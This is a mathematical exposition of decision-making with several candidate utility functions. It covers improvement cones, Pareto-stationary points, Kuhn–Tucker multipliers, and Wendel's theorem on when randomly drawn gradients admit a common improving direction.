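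Her preferences don't determine which of these utilities we started with. By the uniqueness part of the theorem, two sets of utilities represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone together with the constants. Someone who observed all of her choices could not tell whether she had two candidates, three, or the whole interval.

Hu and colleagues use the same pair of cones for general objectives, with gradients in place of utilities. Their cones change at each step because the gradients do, whereas the cones for lotteries stay fixed.

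### Why spread matters and number does not

A utility is redundant if leaving it out would not enlarge the cone of accepted changes. By the bipolar theorem, when there are finitely many utilities, one is redundant exactly when it equals a non-negative combination of the others plus a constant. A hundred utilities of the form (1, b, 0) with b between 0.49 and 0.51 differ on the exchange of B only if x lies in that range. Two utilities with b = 0.2 and b = 0.8 differ on it over a range thirty times as wide. Adding a third with b = 0.9 would raise the upper threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, but adding a thousand with b between 0.2 and 0.8 would not change it.

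With three outcomes, at most two utilities can matter if some change raises them all, because a cone in a plane has only two edges. With a fourth outcome there is no such limit. Consider utilities (1, b, c, 0) for outcomes A, B, C and D, with the points (b, c) on a circle of radius 0.3 around (0.5, 0.5). None of them is an average of the others, so none is redundant. Even so, the number has little effect once the utilities are spread around the circle. Suppose the person holds a fair coin flip between B and C, and can exchange it for A with probability x and D otherwise. With four utilities, at the top, bottom, left and right of the circle, the exchange raises them all if x is above 0.65. With every utility on the circle, the threshold is about 0.71. (The reinforcement learning case uses a circular cone of rewards of this kind.)

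Redundancy also matters when a planner combines the preferences of several people. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, consider a planner who must respect any preference that all individuals share, when each individual has a set of utilities. They cite a 2015 result by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon that every utility the planner uses must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. This limits which utilities the planner may add, but the planner may still drop some. If everyone has the candidates u_1 and u_2 and all the averages between them, a planner could use only u_3, and would then exchange B for the gamble at x = 0.6, although nobody prefers the gamble. Kurata and Nakamura rule this out by also requiring that the planner not rank one lottery at least as good as another unless some individual does. When all individuals have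 the same set of utilities and agree on the order of at least one pair of outcomes, the two requirements together mean that the planner must adopt that set, up to scale and constants. Dropping a utility that is not redundant always widens the cone, adding changes that at least one person had a reason to refuse.

### Infinite families of utilities

The candidates with b from 0.2 to 0.8 form an infinite family, which causes no trouble because it includes its endpoints. Families that lack their endpoints behave differently. For example, a family over the outcomes A, B and C could contain the utility (cos θ, sin θ, 0) for every angle θ strictly between −90° and 90°. The probabilities of A and B are the two controls, and the probability of C is one minus their sum, so the gradients are the unit vectors at these angles. Every candidate gives A a higher utility than C, but some give B a much higher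 utility than A, and others give it a much lower utility than C.

Moving probability from C to A raises every one of these utilities, at rate cos θ. This rate approaches zero as θ approaches 90°, so the margin is zero even though a common improving direction exists. No other direction raises them all. For example, tilting the change by 1° towards B lowers the utility at −89.5°, which is 90.5° away from the tilted direction. The improvement cone is therefore a single ray, and even the smallest error in carrying out the change could lower some utility. Because these utilities are linear, the step can still be as long as the probabilities allow. If they were curved, the guaranteed step length would shrink with the rate, and there might be no step short enough to raise them all.

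Suppose we now add the utility at −90° but not the one at 90°. The new gradient is (0, −1), so a direction that raises this utility must lower the probability of B. But a direction that lowers that probability can't raise all the utilities near 90°, so no direction raises every utility. No multipliers make finitely many of the gradients cancel either, because all of them except (0, −1) have a positive first entry. Both of Gordan's alternatives therefore fail. This can't happen with a finite set, or with any closed and bounded set, because the nearest-point proof still works there. On a closed and bounded set, there is also a smallest rate at which a common improving direction raises the utilities, and it is positive. Kurata and Nakamura assume sets of this kind.

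If we close the family by including both endpoints, it contains (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), whose expected values stay the same when probability moves from C to A. This change then no longer raises every expected utility, although the person's preferences are the same. The strict rule thus depends on which of several equivalent sets we use. We can avoid this by using only utilities whose expected values rise with every change she strictly prefers. McCarthy and colleagues prove that such a set exists whenever the preferences have a multi-utility representation and the set of outcomes is finite or countable (meaning that we can list its members one by one).

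Leonetti proves that for every uncountable set of outcomes, some preferences satisfy the axioms but can't be represented by any set of utilities. McCarthy and colleagues adapt an example from a 1953 paper by Klee to show how the representation can fail under a weaker form of continuity. In the example, a person accepts moving probability from a base outcome to a special outcome s and any n other outcomes, where each of the n gets 1/n² as much as s. She also accepts whatever follows from these changes by independence and transitivity, but she doesn't accept moving probability to s alone.

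We can set the utility of the base outcome to zero. If a utility function is not lowered by any of the accepted changes, it can't give s a negative utility. This is because there are uncountably many other outcomes, so infinitely many of them must have utilities between −N and N for some number N. Any n of these together contribute at most N/n, which goes to zero as n grows. Every utility function that fits the changes she accepts therefore also fits the one she refuses. If the other outcomes formed a list, we could give s utility −1 and the k-th outcome utility 2k, and this function would fit the changes she accepts but not the one she refuses. The original theorem of Dubra and colleagues covers some uncountable sets of outcomes, but it requires a stronger form of continuity.

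### An objection to adding disputed changes

Some philosophers reject one consequence of convexity, that a lottery can belong to the cone even when the candidate utilities disagree about each of its outcomes. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She doesn't prefer gaining four apples and losing two oranges to what she has now, nor gaining four oranges and losing two apples. A coin flip between these trades has an expected gain of one apple and one orange. If her candidate utilities are the number of apples and the number of oranges, the flip raises both expected utilities, so it belongs to the cone.

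Lederman argues that she should not prefer the flip, because she will get only one of its outcomes and prefers neither to what she has. Under his principle of Negative Dominance, someone who strictly prefers one lottery to another must strictly prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. He shows that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, the principle conflicts with independence. He constructs a consistent theory that replaces independence with a weaker version. This is a serious problem for the geometry, because without independence the difference q − p may no longer determine whether a change is acceptable.

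*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses the same principle, and another called Personal Good, to argue against incompleteness. If that argument succeeded, only one utility would remain and the cone would be a half-space. But the paper acknowledges that the two principles also conflict when values are complete, for lotteries with infinitely many outcomes and unboundedly large populations, which makes it harder to blame incompleteness for the conflict.

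The objection is most convincing for a single flip, which is certain to leave the consumer with less of one fruit. A package of a hundred such flips would leave her with more of both fruits with a probability above 99.9%. Negative Dominance would let her accept the package, because some of its outcomes are better on both counts, but she misses out on it if she refuses each flip separately. Still, the cone only guarantees that every expected utility rises before the coin lands. Anyone who also wants the veto to hold afterwards must apply the test to each outcome of the lottery, and far fewer changes will pass.

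## Two utilities with different ideal points: how common improvements vanish at a Pareto-optimal point

The gradient of an expected utility is the same at every lottery. Most other utilities curve, so their gradients differ from point to point, and a common improving direction may exist at one point and not at another. Suppose the two controls are the temperature and humidity of a room, in units that put the middle of each scale at 0. Two candidate utilities agree that the best humidity is 0, but one puts the best temperature at −1 and the other at 1:

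u_1 = −|x − a|² and u_2 = −|x − b|², with a = (−1, 0) and b = (1, 0).

Each utility falls with the squared distance from its ideal point. Smale (1975) uses such a pair in *Global Analysis and Economics* as his first example of how several functions can rise together.

At x = (0, h), the temperature is halfway between the two ideals and the humidity is too high by h. The gradients are

g_1 = 2(a − x) = (−2, −2h) and g_2 = 2(b − x) = (2, −2h).

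Both utilities rise as humidity falls, and they differ only in their ideal temperature. The angle between the gradients is 2 arctan(1/h), so the formula for two utilities gives arctan(h)/180° as the share of directions that improve both.

| Excess humidity h | Angle between gradients | Share of directions that improve both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.4° | 46.8% |
| 1 | 90° | 25% |
| 0.1 | 168.6° | 3.2% |
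| 0 | 180° | 0 |

When h = 10, both ideal points lie in almost the same direction, and the share of directions that improve both utilities is close to one half, the maximum for two utilities. When h = 0, the gradients are (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Neither utility is at its peak, but raising either one requires a change in temperature that lowers the other.

The share can also drop suddenly. Suppose x approaches a from the left, along the points (−1 − ε, 0). Both gradients then point to the right, so half of all directions improve both utilities, however small ε is. At a itself, g_1 is zero and the share drops to zero. The margin is a better sign that x is near a, since it equals 2ε on this path. Hu and colleagues note that the distance from the origin to the gradient hull varies continuously with x, so it must approach zero as x approaches any point where the gradients cancel.

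### Why an optimum leaves no common improvement

Suppose that x is Pareto-optimal and also interior, which means that every point close enough to x is available. Suppose too that some direction v has g_i·v > 0 for every i. By the definition of the derivative,

u_i(x + tv) = u_i(x) + t(g_i·v) + r_i(t),

where the remainder r_i(t) shrinks faster than t. For each utility there is therefore some t_i > 0 such that the remainder is too small to cancel the gain t(g_i·v) for any positive t below t_i. Choose t smaller than all the t_i, and small enough that x + tv is available. This point is higher than x on every utility, which contradicts the assumption that x is Pareto-optimal. So no such v exists.

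The proof uses only points near x, so it also applies when x is Pareto-optimal only among nearby points. Weak Pareto optimality is enough, because every utility is higher at x + tv than at x.

When no direction improves both utilities, Gordan's theorem gives multipliers that make the gradients cancel. In the example, this happens exactly on the straight segment from a to b, the only place where the gradients point in opposite directions or one of them is zero. Smale calls the set of points with an empty improvement cone the critical Pareto set. Here it is a curve, but in general its dimension depends on the number of utilities, as we will see in the case with random gradients.

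### Multipliers as rates of exchange

At the point (s, 0) on the segment, the gradients cancel under the multipliers

λ_1 = (1 − s)/2 and λ_2 = (1 + s)/2.

At s = 0.5 the multipliers are 1/4 and 3/4. Any small change then satisfies ¼Δu_1 + ¾Δu_2 ≈ 0, so raising u_1 by 0.03 lowers u_2 by about 0.01. The multipliers give the rate at which one utility falls as the other rises at that point. Kuhn and Tucker (1951), in *Nonlinear Programming*, interpret such weights as the prices of several goods that a producer wants to make.

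The multiplier on u_2 is larger at s = 0.5 because the point is closer to b, where the gradient of u_2 is shorter, not because u_2 matters more. Changing the units of u_2 would also change its multiplier. The multipliers describe a point, so someone who doesn't know how to weigh the two candidates can't learn how from them.

In this example, x also maximises the sum of the utilities weighted by the multipliers, because λ_1 u_1 + λ_2 u_2 peaks at λ_1 a + λ_2 b, which is (s, 0). Someone who maximised ¼u_1 + ¾u_2 would end up at (0.5, 0). Someone who only made changes that raised both utilities, without adding them, might end up there too.

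The multipliers may not be unique. If a third candidate also had its ideal point at b, the weight of 3/4 could be split between it and u_2 in any proportion. *Optimization on Pareto sets* (2023) shows that more than one set of multipliers is possible only when the gradients span fewer than m − 1 dimensions.

### How far a common improvement reaches

Moving from x to a new point raises u_1 exactly when the new point is closer to a than x is, which means it lies inside the disc around a whose edge passes through x. Similarly, the move raises u_2 exactly when the new point lies inside the disc around b whose edge passes through x. Both discs have radius √(1 + h²), and they overlap in a lens with corners at (0, h) and (0, −h). A move of any size raises both utilities exactly when it ends inside this lens.

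The lens is 2h high and 2(√(1 + h²) − 1) wide. At h = 1 it is 2 high and 0.83 wide, while at h = 0.1 it is 0.2 high and only 0.01 wide. Between these two values of h the share of improving directions falls by a factor of eight, but the area of the lens falls from 1.14 to 0.0013, a factor of about 860. (This is one reason why random changes of a fixed size do worse than random directions, which a later case takes up.)

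The lens also limits where a series of common improvements can end. Smale studies paths along which every utility keeps rising. From (0, 1), such a path can reach any point of the segment with a temperature between about −0.41 and 0.41. Requiring every candidate to gain does not settle which of these points the path reaches, so the order of the changes can determine which candidate gains more.

For utilities of other shapes, the margin ρ gives a guaranteed step length. Every utility initially rises at a rate of at least ρ along the unit direction that attains the margin. If no gradient changes faster than L per unit of distance, then by the earlier bound, any step in that direction shorter than 2ρ/L raises every utility. In the example, the point of the gradient hull nearest the origin is (0, −2h), so ρ = 2h. The gradients change at rate L = 2, so the bound is 2h, exactly the height of the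 lens.

The bound is exact here because both utilities curve downwards at the full rate L in every direction. Utilities that curve less can allow longer steps. If every utility curves downwards at a rate of at least μ > 0, the step length also has an upper limit. In any direction, some utility initially rises no faster than ρ, so it gains at most tρ − μt²/2 over a step of length t, and any common improvement must be shorter than 2ρ/μ. A small margin ρ then means that little is left to gain. Without such curvature, a small margin could just mean that the utilities rise slowly over a long distance.

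The algorithm that Fliege and colleagues analyse moves by a multiple of the point in the hull nearest the origin, halving the multiple until every objective improves by enough. They prove that the multiple never falls below a fixed positive number, which depends on L. The steps still shrink, because the nearest point approaches the origin. Here a constant multiple of 1/4 would move x from (0, 1) to (0, 0.5), then to (0, 0.25) and so on, getting closer to the segment without reaching it.

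### Stationary points that are not optimal

Finding multipliers proves that x is Pareto-stationary, which for concave utilities makes it at least weakly Pareto-optimal. The reason is that a concave function never rises above its tangent plane, so for any other point y,

u_i(y) ≤ u_i(x) + g_i·(y − x).

If every utility were higher at y than at x, every g_i·(y − x) would be positive, and y − x would be a common improving direction. When the utilities are strictly concave and y differs from x, every g_i·(y − x) is positive even if y is only no lower than x on each utility. A stationary point is therefore fully Pareto-optimal under strict concavity. *Point Convergence Analysis of the Accelerated Gradient Method for Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) lists this result alongside the weaker one.

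Without concavity, the point may be as bad as possible in some directions. Change the example so that both candidates dislike moderate humidity:

u_1 = −(x_1 + 1)² + x_2² and u_2 = −(x_1 − 1)² + x_2².

At (0, h) the gradients are (−2, 2h) and (2, 2h), the mirror images of the earlier ones. The share of improving directions is again 25% at h = 1, 3.2% at h = 0.1 and zero at h = 0. But raising or lowering humidity by 0.1 from (0, 0) now increases both utilities by 0.01. Their average, −1 − x_1² + x_2², has a saddle point at (0, 0). The gradients at (0, 0) are not enough to distinguish this case from the original one.

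An improvement like this is second-order, meaning that each utility's rate of change is zero at the start and its gain grows with the square of the step. Sometimes a second-order improvement requires a curved path. Let u_1 = x_1 + 3x_2² and u_2 = −x_1 − x_2². At the origin the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and changing x_2 alone raises u_1 but lowers u_2. If x_1 also changes by −2x_2², both utilities rise by x_2².

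So the second-order test has to use the weighted sum of the utilities, because checking each utility separately would miss this path. With equal multipliers the sum is x_2², which curves upwards. By Smale's test, x is stable if the gradients span m − 1 dimensions and the weighted sum instead curves downwards in every direction along which all the rates are zero. Stable here means that a path of common improvements that starts close enough to x and ends at a stationary point ends close to x.

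Smale also describes an arc of the worst kind of stationary point. Let the two utilities be the first two coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. The arc is the quarter of the equator where both coordinates are negative. Moving along it raises one utility and lowers the other, but moving towards either pole raises both. From the middle of the arc, a walk of length 0.1 towards either pole adds about 0.0035 to each utility.

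Even a stable point may not be Pareto-optimal, because a large move might still raise every utility. With one control, let

u_1 = x³ − 3x² + x and u_2 = x³ − 3x² − x.

At x = 0 the rates are 1 and −1, and the average of the utilities curves downwards, so every short move lowers one of them. But a move to x = 4 raises u_1 from 0 to 20 and u_2 from 0 to 12, and any move to the right longer than about 3.3 raises both. Smale finds the same problem in an exchange between two traders, one of whom has non-convex preferences. A series of small trades can stop at a stable point even though one large trade would make both traders better off.

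Ruling out such moves in general requires comparing x with every available point. *An Adaptive Projected-Gradient Algorithm for Sample-Average Approximations of Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives this as the reason for designing an algorithm to find stationary points when the objectives are not convex.

### What constraints add

The proof that an optimum has no common improving direction assumed that the optimum is in the interior of the available set. At an optimum on the edge, such directions may exist, but they lead outside the set. Suppose a regulation requires a humidity of at least 0.5. At (0, 0.5), 14.8% of directions improve both original utilities, but they all lower humidity below 0.5, which the regulation forbids.

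Kuhn and Tucker extend the multiplier test to such points. They write each constraint as a function that must not be negative, here x_2 − 0.5, and include the gradients of the constraints that bind at x. Under a condition on the shape of the available set, an optimum then has multipliers that satisfy

λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_m g_m + κ_1 c_1 + … + κ_k c_k = 0,

where c_j is the gradient of a binding constraint and κ_j ≥ 0. A binding constraint therefore works like an extra utility that may stay level but must not fall, as in Motzkin's theorem. At (0, 0.5) the equation is

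½(−2, −1) + ½(2, −1) + 1(0, 1) = (0, 0).

The multiplier on the constraint is the rate at which the weighted sum of the utilities would rise if the constraint were relaxed. Lowering the required humidity by 0.01 would allow both utilities to rise by about 0.01. When the utilities and the constraint functions are all concave and every utility has positive weight, the equation is also sufficient for Pareto optimality.

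The condition on the shape of the set excludes cusps. In Kuhn and Tucker's example, both controls must be non-negative and x_2 can be no larger than (1 − x_1)³, so the available set narrows to a sharp point at (1, 0). Let u_1 = x_1 and u_2 = 2x_1, so that (1, 0) is the best point for both. The gradients of the two binding constraints there are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and no combination of them can cancel the utility gradients, (1, 0) and (2, 0). The constraints permit a move to the right to first order, but no available point lies in that direction. Kuhn and Tucker's condition, the constraint qualification, requires every direction that the constraints permit to first order to be tangent to a path inside the set. If it fails, the absence of multipliers does not prove that a common improvement exists.

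### When a utility has zero weight

At b, the second utility peaks, so its gradient is zero and the multipliers are 0 and 1. A step of 0.1 from b towards a raises u_1 by 0.39 and lowers u_2 by 0.01. A step of 0.01 raises u_1 by about 0.04 and lowers u_2 by 0.0001. The ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as the step gets shorter.

Kuhn and Tucker credit C. B. Tompkins with noticing the same thing for the utilities x and 2x − x² at x = 1, and they exclude such optima as not "proper". Geoffrion's *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization* (1967) showed that some of these optima still meet their definition. For example, if the utilities are x² and −x³ and x can't be negative, both rates of change are zero at x = 0, so a first-order test shows no gain. But moving to x = 0.01 raises the first utility by 100 times as much as it lowers the second.

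Geoffrion himself defines an optimum as proper if there is a number M such that, whenever a change raises one utility, some other utility falls by at least 1/M times as much. He proves that any point that maximises a weighted sum of the utilities with strictly positive weights is proper. At (0.5, 0), where the weights are 1/4 and 3/4, no change of any size can raise one utility by more than three times as much as it lowers the other.

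The veto is hardest to defend at these points. The usual reason for refusing to trade one utility against another is that nobody knows the exchange rate between them. At b, the exchange rate hardly matters, because at any fixed positive rate a short enough step towards a is worth taking. The veto still forbids that step because it lowers u_2.

A zero multiplier can also mean that some utilities can rise without lowering the others, as in the example for Stiemke's theorem. Gebken, Peitz and Dellnitz (2018), in *On the hierarchical structure of Pareto critical sets*, consider three utilities like those in the room example, with ideal points at (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (0, 1). The Pareto-optimal points form the triangle with these corners. On each edge, one utility has a zero multiplier, and the edge is the Pareto-optimal set of the other two.

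At (0, −1), the middle of the bottom edge, the gradients are (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 4). Moving up by 0.1 raises the third utility by 0.39 and lowers each of the others by 0.01, so the point is Pareto-optimal. Now suppose that the first two utilities depend only on the first control, with u_1 = −(x_1 + 1)² and u_2 = −(x_1 − 1)². The three gradients at (0, −1) are unchanged, but moving up no longer lowers the first two utilities. The point is now only weakly Pareto-optimal, and the third utility can keep rising until x reaches (0, 1).

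## Utilities with randomly drawn gradients: why more dimensions help

In the blocked library case, with gradients (2, 1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −3), every change to the opening hours and the book budget lowers at least one of the three utilities. Suppose that the library also has a meeting room and can choose how many hours a week to rent it out. The rent reduces what the library costs taxpayers, so each hour raises u_3 by 1, and the other two utilities don't depend on it. The gradients now have three entries:

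g_1 = (2, 1, 0), g_2 = (−1, 2, 0), g_3 = (−1, −3, 1).

Moving in the direction v = (0, 1, 4) means spending another thousand pounds on books and renting out the room for four more hours. This raises the three utilities at rates 1, 2 and 1. The first two controls affect the utilities as before, but the third lets the library compensate taxpayers for the books.

### When a common improvement is certain

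With the third control, the library can choose the three rates freely. To raise every utility at rate 5, for example, it has to solve

2v_1 + v_2 = 5, −v_1 + 2v_2 = 5, −v_1 − 3v_2 + v_3 = 5.

The first two equations give v_1 = 1 and v_2 = 3, and the third then gives v_3 = 15. The equations would also have a solution with any other numbers on the right-hand side.

This works whenever the gradients are linearly independent, meaning that a combination of them is zero only if every coefficient is zero. As in the proof of Stiemke's theorem, the lists of rates from all directions form a linear subspace whose dimension is the number of independent gradients. If all m gradients are independent, the subspace contains every possible list, so for any chosen rates r_i, some direction v satisfies g_i·v = r_i for every i. This agrees with Gordan's theorem, since independent gradients can't cancel unless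 every multiplier is zero.

With n controls, at most n gradients can be linearly independent. If there are m ≤ n gradients, they are dependent only by coincidence. If m > n, they are always dependent, and a common improving direction exists unless the gradients cancel when weighted by some nonnegative multipliers that are not all zero. How often they cancel depends on how the gradients arise, and the simplest assumption is that they are random.

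### Wendel's theorem

In bocce, players throw balls towards a small target ball. In *From Bocce to Positivity*, Morrison (2013) recalls a game in which all eight balls landed on one side of the target, and calculates how likely that was. If the target is the origin and each ball marks the tip of one utility's gradient, this is the probability that eight utilities over two controls have a common improving direction.

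Suppose m utilities have gradients in the plane that are drawn independently, and each gradient is as likely to point in any direction as in the opposite one. Some direction improves every utility if all the gradients lie on one side of a line through the origin. In that case, exactly one gradient has all the others within the next half-turn anticlockwise. Any particular gradient has this property with probability 1/2^(m−1), because each of the other m − 1 gradients lies within that half-turn with probability 1/2. No two gradients can both have the property, so the probability that some direction improves every utility is m/2^(m−1). This is 3/4 for three utilities and 1/16 for eight.

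In higher dimensions "anticlockwise" has no meaning, and the answer needs another argument, which comes from Wendel (1962), in *A Problem in Geometric Probability*. It has two assumptions. Reversing any of the gradients must leave the joint probability distribution unchanged, and any n of the gradients must be linearly independent with probability one. The chance that m utilities over n controls have a common improving direction is then

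P(n, m) = 2^−(m−1) × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

The proof starts by fixing the gradients except for their signs. There are 2^m ways to choose the signs, and by the first assumption they are equally likely. So we only need to count the choices that allow a common improvement.

The hyperplanes perpendicular to the m gradients cut the space of directions into regions. Within a region, each utility either rises in every direction or falls in every direction. Reversing the gradients of the utilities that fall makes every direction in that region a common improvement. Conversely, if some choice of signs for the gradients allows a common improvement v, then v lies in the region with that pattern of rises and falls. The number of sign choices that allow a common improvement therefore equals the number of regions. In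 the library case with two controls, three lines cut the plane into six sectors, so six of the eight sign choices allow a common improvement. The other two are the original gradients and the same gradients all reversed.

The second step is to count the regions, R(n, m). Adding the last hyperplane cuts some of the existing regions in two. The pieces of the new hyperplane that do the cutting are the regions into which the other m − 1 hyperplanes divide it, and the new hyperplane has n − 1 dimensions. So

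R(n, m) = R(n, m−1) + R(n−1, m−1).

A single hyperplane makes two regions, and in one dimension there are always two, left and right of the origin. The solution is twice the sum in brackets above, because C(m−2, k) + C(m−2, k−1) = C(m−1, k). Dividing by 2^m gives Wendel's formula. Morrison traces the count to Ludwig Schläfli, who found it between 1850 and 1852, though it was not published until 1901, six years after his death.

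With 10 controls, a common improving direction is certain to exist for 10 utilities. The probability that one exists is 0.91 for 15 utilities, 0.5 for 20 and 0.03 for 30. Adding an eleventh control would raise the probability for 20 utilities to 0.68.

The assumption that any n gradients are linearly independent can fail if their entries take only a few values. Suppose each control raises or lowers each utility by 1, with equal probability. Two gradients are then exactly opposed with probability 1/4 over two controls, but only 1/1,024 over ten. Tikhomirov (2023), in *On the Probability That Convex Hull of Random Points Contains the Origin*, proves that for independent, symmetric entries with light tails, the error in Wendel's formula shrinks exponentially as n grows.

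### The same count by moving the gradients

In *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026) prove Wendel's formula without using hyperplanes. They first show that the number of favourable sign choices is the same for every set of gradients in general position (any n of them linearly independent), then count those choices for one convenient set.

The proof compares two sets of gradients by gradually moving one until it matches the other. The count can change only when the origin crosses the boundary of the gradient hull for some choice of signs. When this happens, some n of the gradients are linearly dependent, a situation called a wall. The proof pairs each affected choice of signs with the choice that reverses those n gradients. As the gradients cross the wall, the origin enters one hull of the pair and leaves the other, so the count stays the same.

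For example, unit gradients in the plane at 0°, 120° and 290° have no common improving direction. Turning the third to 310° creates one, and on the way the third passes through 300°, where it is exactly opposite the second. If the second and third gradients are both reversed, the same turn takes the three from 0°, 300° and 110°, where they have a common improving direction, to 0°, 300° and 130°, where they have none.

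For the convenient set, Kabluchko and Tarasov choose numbers τ_1 < … < τ_m and let

g_i = (1, τ_i, τ_i², …, τ_i^(n−1)).

The rate g_i·v is then the value at τ_i of the polynomial whose coefficients are the entries of v. This polynomial has degree at most n − 1, so it changes sign at most n − 1 times, and we can place its roots in any gaps between the τ_i. It can therefore match a pattern of signs exactly when the pattern changes sign at most n − 1 times. For a pattern with k changes, there are two choices for the first sign and C(m−1, k) ways to choose the gaps where the sign changes, and summing over k from 0 to n − 1 again gives Wendel's formula. An extra control helps because it allows one more change of sign.

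The proof doesn't require the gradients to be statistically independent or to have the same distribution. Morrison shows that the probability is still P(n, m) even if we fix the first gradient and draw only the others at random.

### The threshold at twice as many utilities as controls

The bracketed sum divided by 2^(m−1) is the probability of at most n − 1 heads in m − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When m = 2n, there are 2n − 1 tosses, so at most n − 1 heads means more tails than heads. The number of tosses is odd, so a tie is impossible and more tails is as likely as more heads. P(n, 2n) is therefore exactly 1/2.

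Morrison also gives a geometric reason. The lists of rates that directions can produce form a random n-dimensional subspace of the m-dimensional space of all lists. The lists of coefficients that make the gradients cancel form the perpendicular subspace, which has m − n dimensions. By Gordan's theorem, either the first subspace contains a list of positive rates or the second contains a set of multipliers. If m = 2n, both subspaces have n dimensions, so the two outcomes are equally likely. With fewer utilities, the first subspace has more dimensions than the second, which makes a list of positive rates more likely. The reverse holds with more utilities.

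The change from likely to unlikely becomes sharper as the number of controls grows:

| Controls n | P at m = n | P at m = 1.5n | P at m = 2n | P at m = 3n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1 | over 0.9999 | 0.5 | under 0.00000001 |

The coin tosses explain this too. Suppose we add controls one at a time, each with random effects on the m utilities, until a common improving direction appears. The number of controls needed has the same distribution as one plus the number of heads in m − 1 tosses. Morrison's sentence leaves out the "one plus", but the formula just before it includes it. For 20 utilities, the average is 10.5 controls, with a standard deviation of 2.2. For 2,000 utilities, the average is 1,000.5, with a standard deviation of 22. The average grows in proportion to m, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion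 to the square root of m.

Hug and Schneider (2021) show in *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* that, as n grows, P approaches 1 exponentially fast if m/n stays below 2 by a fixed amount, and 0 exponentially fast if it stays above 2 by a fixed amount. P can approach a value strictly between 0 and 1 only when m differs from 2n by roughly a fixed multiple of √n. With 100 controls, P falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as m goes from about 183 to 219, and with 10,000 controls, as m goes from about 19,820 to 20,180. The second range is ten times as wide as the first, but a tenth as wide relative to n.

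### Symmetric draws as the worst case

Wendel's first assumption means that the candidate utilities have no tendency to agree. This is pessimistic if they are rival accounts of the same person's values, since such accounts will usually agree about many changes.

Wagner and Welzl (2001), in *A continuous analogue of the Upper Bound Theorem*, show that if the gradients are independent draws from a single continuous distribution, the probability of a common improving direction is at least P(n, m), with equality only if every half-space bounded by a hyperplane through the origin has probability 1/2. Every direction is then equally likely to raise or lower a randomly drawn utility. Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021), in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*, extend the bound to distributions that are not continuous, provided that n draws have zero probability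 of cancelling.

For instance, suppose each of three gradients is equally likely to come from a tight cluster around (2, 1), (−1, 2) or (−1, −3), the gradients of the blocked library case. They cancel only if they come from three different clusters, which has probability 6/27, or about 0.22, compared with 0.25 for symmetric draws.

The worst-case result requires all the gradients to come from the same distribution. If the first gradient always came from the first cluster, the second from the second and the third from the third, the library would always be stuck. The gradients must also be independent. If one utility is always the exact opposite of another, no direction improves both, however many controls there are. The result is therefore reassuring when someone samples the candidates from one population of reasonable views, but it guarantees nothing when someone picks them because they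 disagree with each other.

Hayakawa and colleagues also bound how far partial agreement raises the threshold. Let α be the smallest chance, over all directions, that a randomly drawn utility fails to rise. It is 1/2 for symmetric draws and smaller if some direction suits most of the population. With n controls, the chance that a common improving direction exists stays above one half while there are fewer than 1/(2α) utilities, and is below 1/2^n once there are 3n/α. If the best direction fails for 1% of the population and there are ten controls, these bounds are 50 and 3,000 utilities, compared with a threshold of 20 for symmetric draws. The bounds are far apart, but they show that partial agreement raises the threshold without removing it. Unless α is zero, enough draws will eventually block every direction.

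### How much space the stationary points fill

Wendel's theorem gives the probability that the utilities conflict at a given point. When the gradients vary from point to point, we can also ask how large the set of Pareto-stationary points is.

At a stationary point x, λ_1 g_1(x) + … + λ_m g_m(x) = 0 for some multipliers that sum to one. This gives n equations, one for each control. The unknowns are the n coordinates of x and m − 1 of the multipliers, which determine the last one. Each equation normally removes one dimension, so the set of solutions has n + (m − 1) − n = m − 1 dimensions. For two utilities, it is a curve, like the segment between the two ideal points in the room example.

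Gebken and colleagues use a precise form of this count, due to Claus Hillermeier. If the n equations are independent to first order at every solution, the pairs of points and positive multipliers form a smooth surface with m − 1 dimensions. When m ≤ n, Smale's approach starts from the points where the gradients are linearly dependent. *Singular Continuation* (2010) recounts that these points also form a smooth surface for typical utilities, barring special coincidences. The stationary points are the points on this surface where the coefficients of the linear dependence can all be non-negative.

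The set of stationary points usually has edges and corners. De Melo proved in 1976 that for generic smooth utilities it consists of smooth pieces whose boundaries are pieces of lower dimension. If the utilities are strictly concave and m ≤ n, the Pareto-optimal set is shaped like a segment, triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional equivalent, though it may be bent. *Hierarchical stratification of Pareto sets* (2014) describes the locally Pareto-optimal points in non-pathological cases without concavity as an (m − 1)-dimensional set with borders and corners.

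So when m ≤ n, the stationary set generically has fewer dimensions than the space and fills no volume. When m > n, it can fill open regions. With two controls and ideal points at (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (0, 1), as in the earlier example, the stationary points fill a solid triangle. A point chosen at random from the square with corners at (±2, ±2) lies in this triangle with probability 1/8.

Now add a third control for which all three utilities have the same ideal value, 0. The triangle is then a flat surface in three-dimensional space, so a randomly chosen point has zero probability of lying exactly on it. As in the room example, the margin at height h above the triangle is 2h, so points close to it are nearly stuck.

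Stationary regions first become possible at m = n + 1, while Wendel's threshold is at m = 2n. For utilities that fall with the squared distance from an ideal point, x is stationary exactly when it lies in the convex hull of the ideal points. With ten controls and 11 ideal points in general position, this hull has positive volume. But if the ideal points are drawn independently from a distribution symmetric about x, as Wendel's theorem assumes, the hull contains x with probability only 1/1,024. With 20 ideal points, the probability is 1/2.

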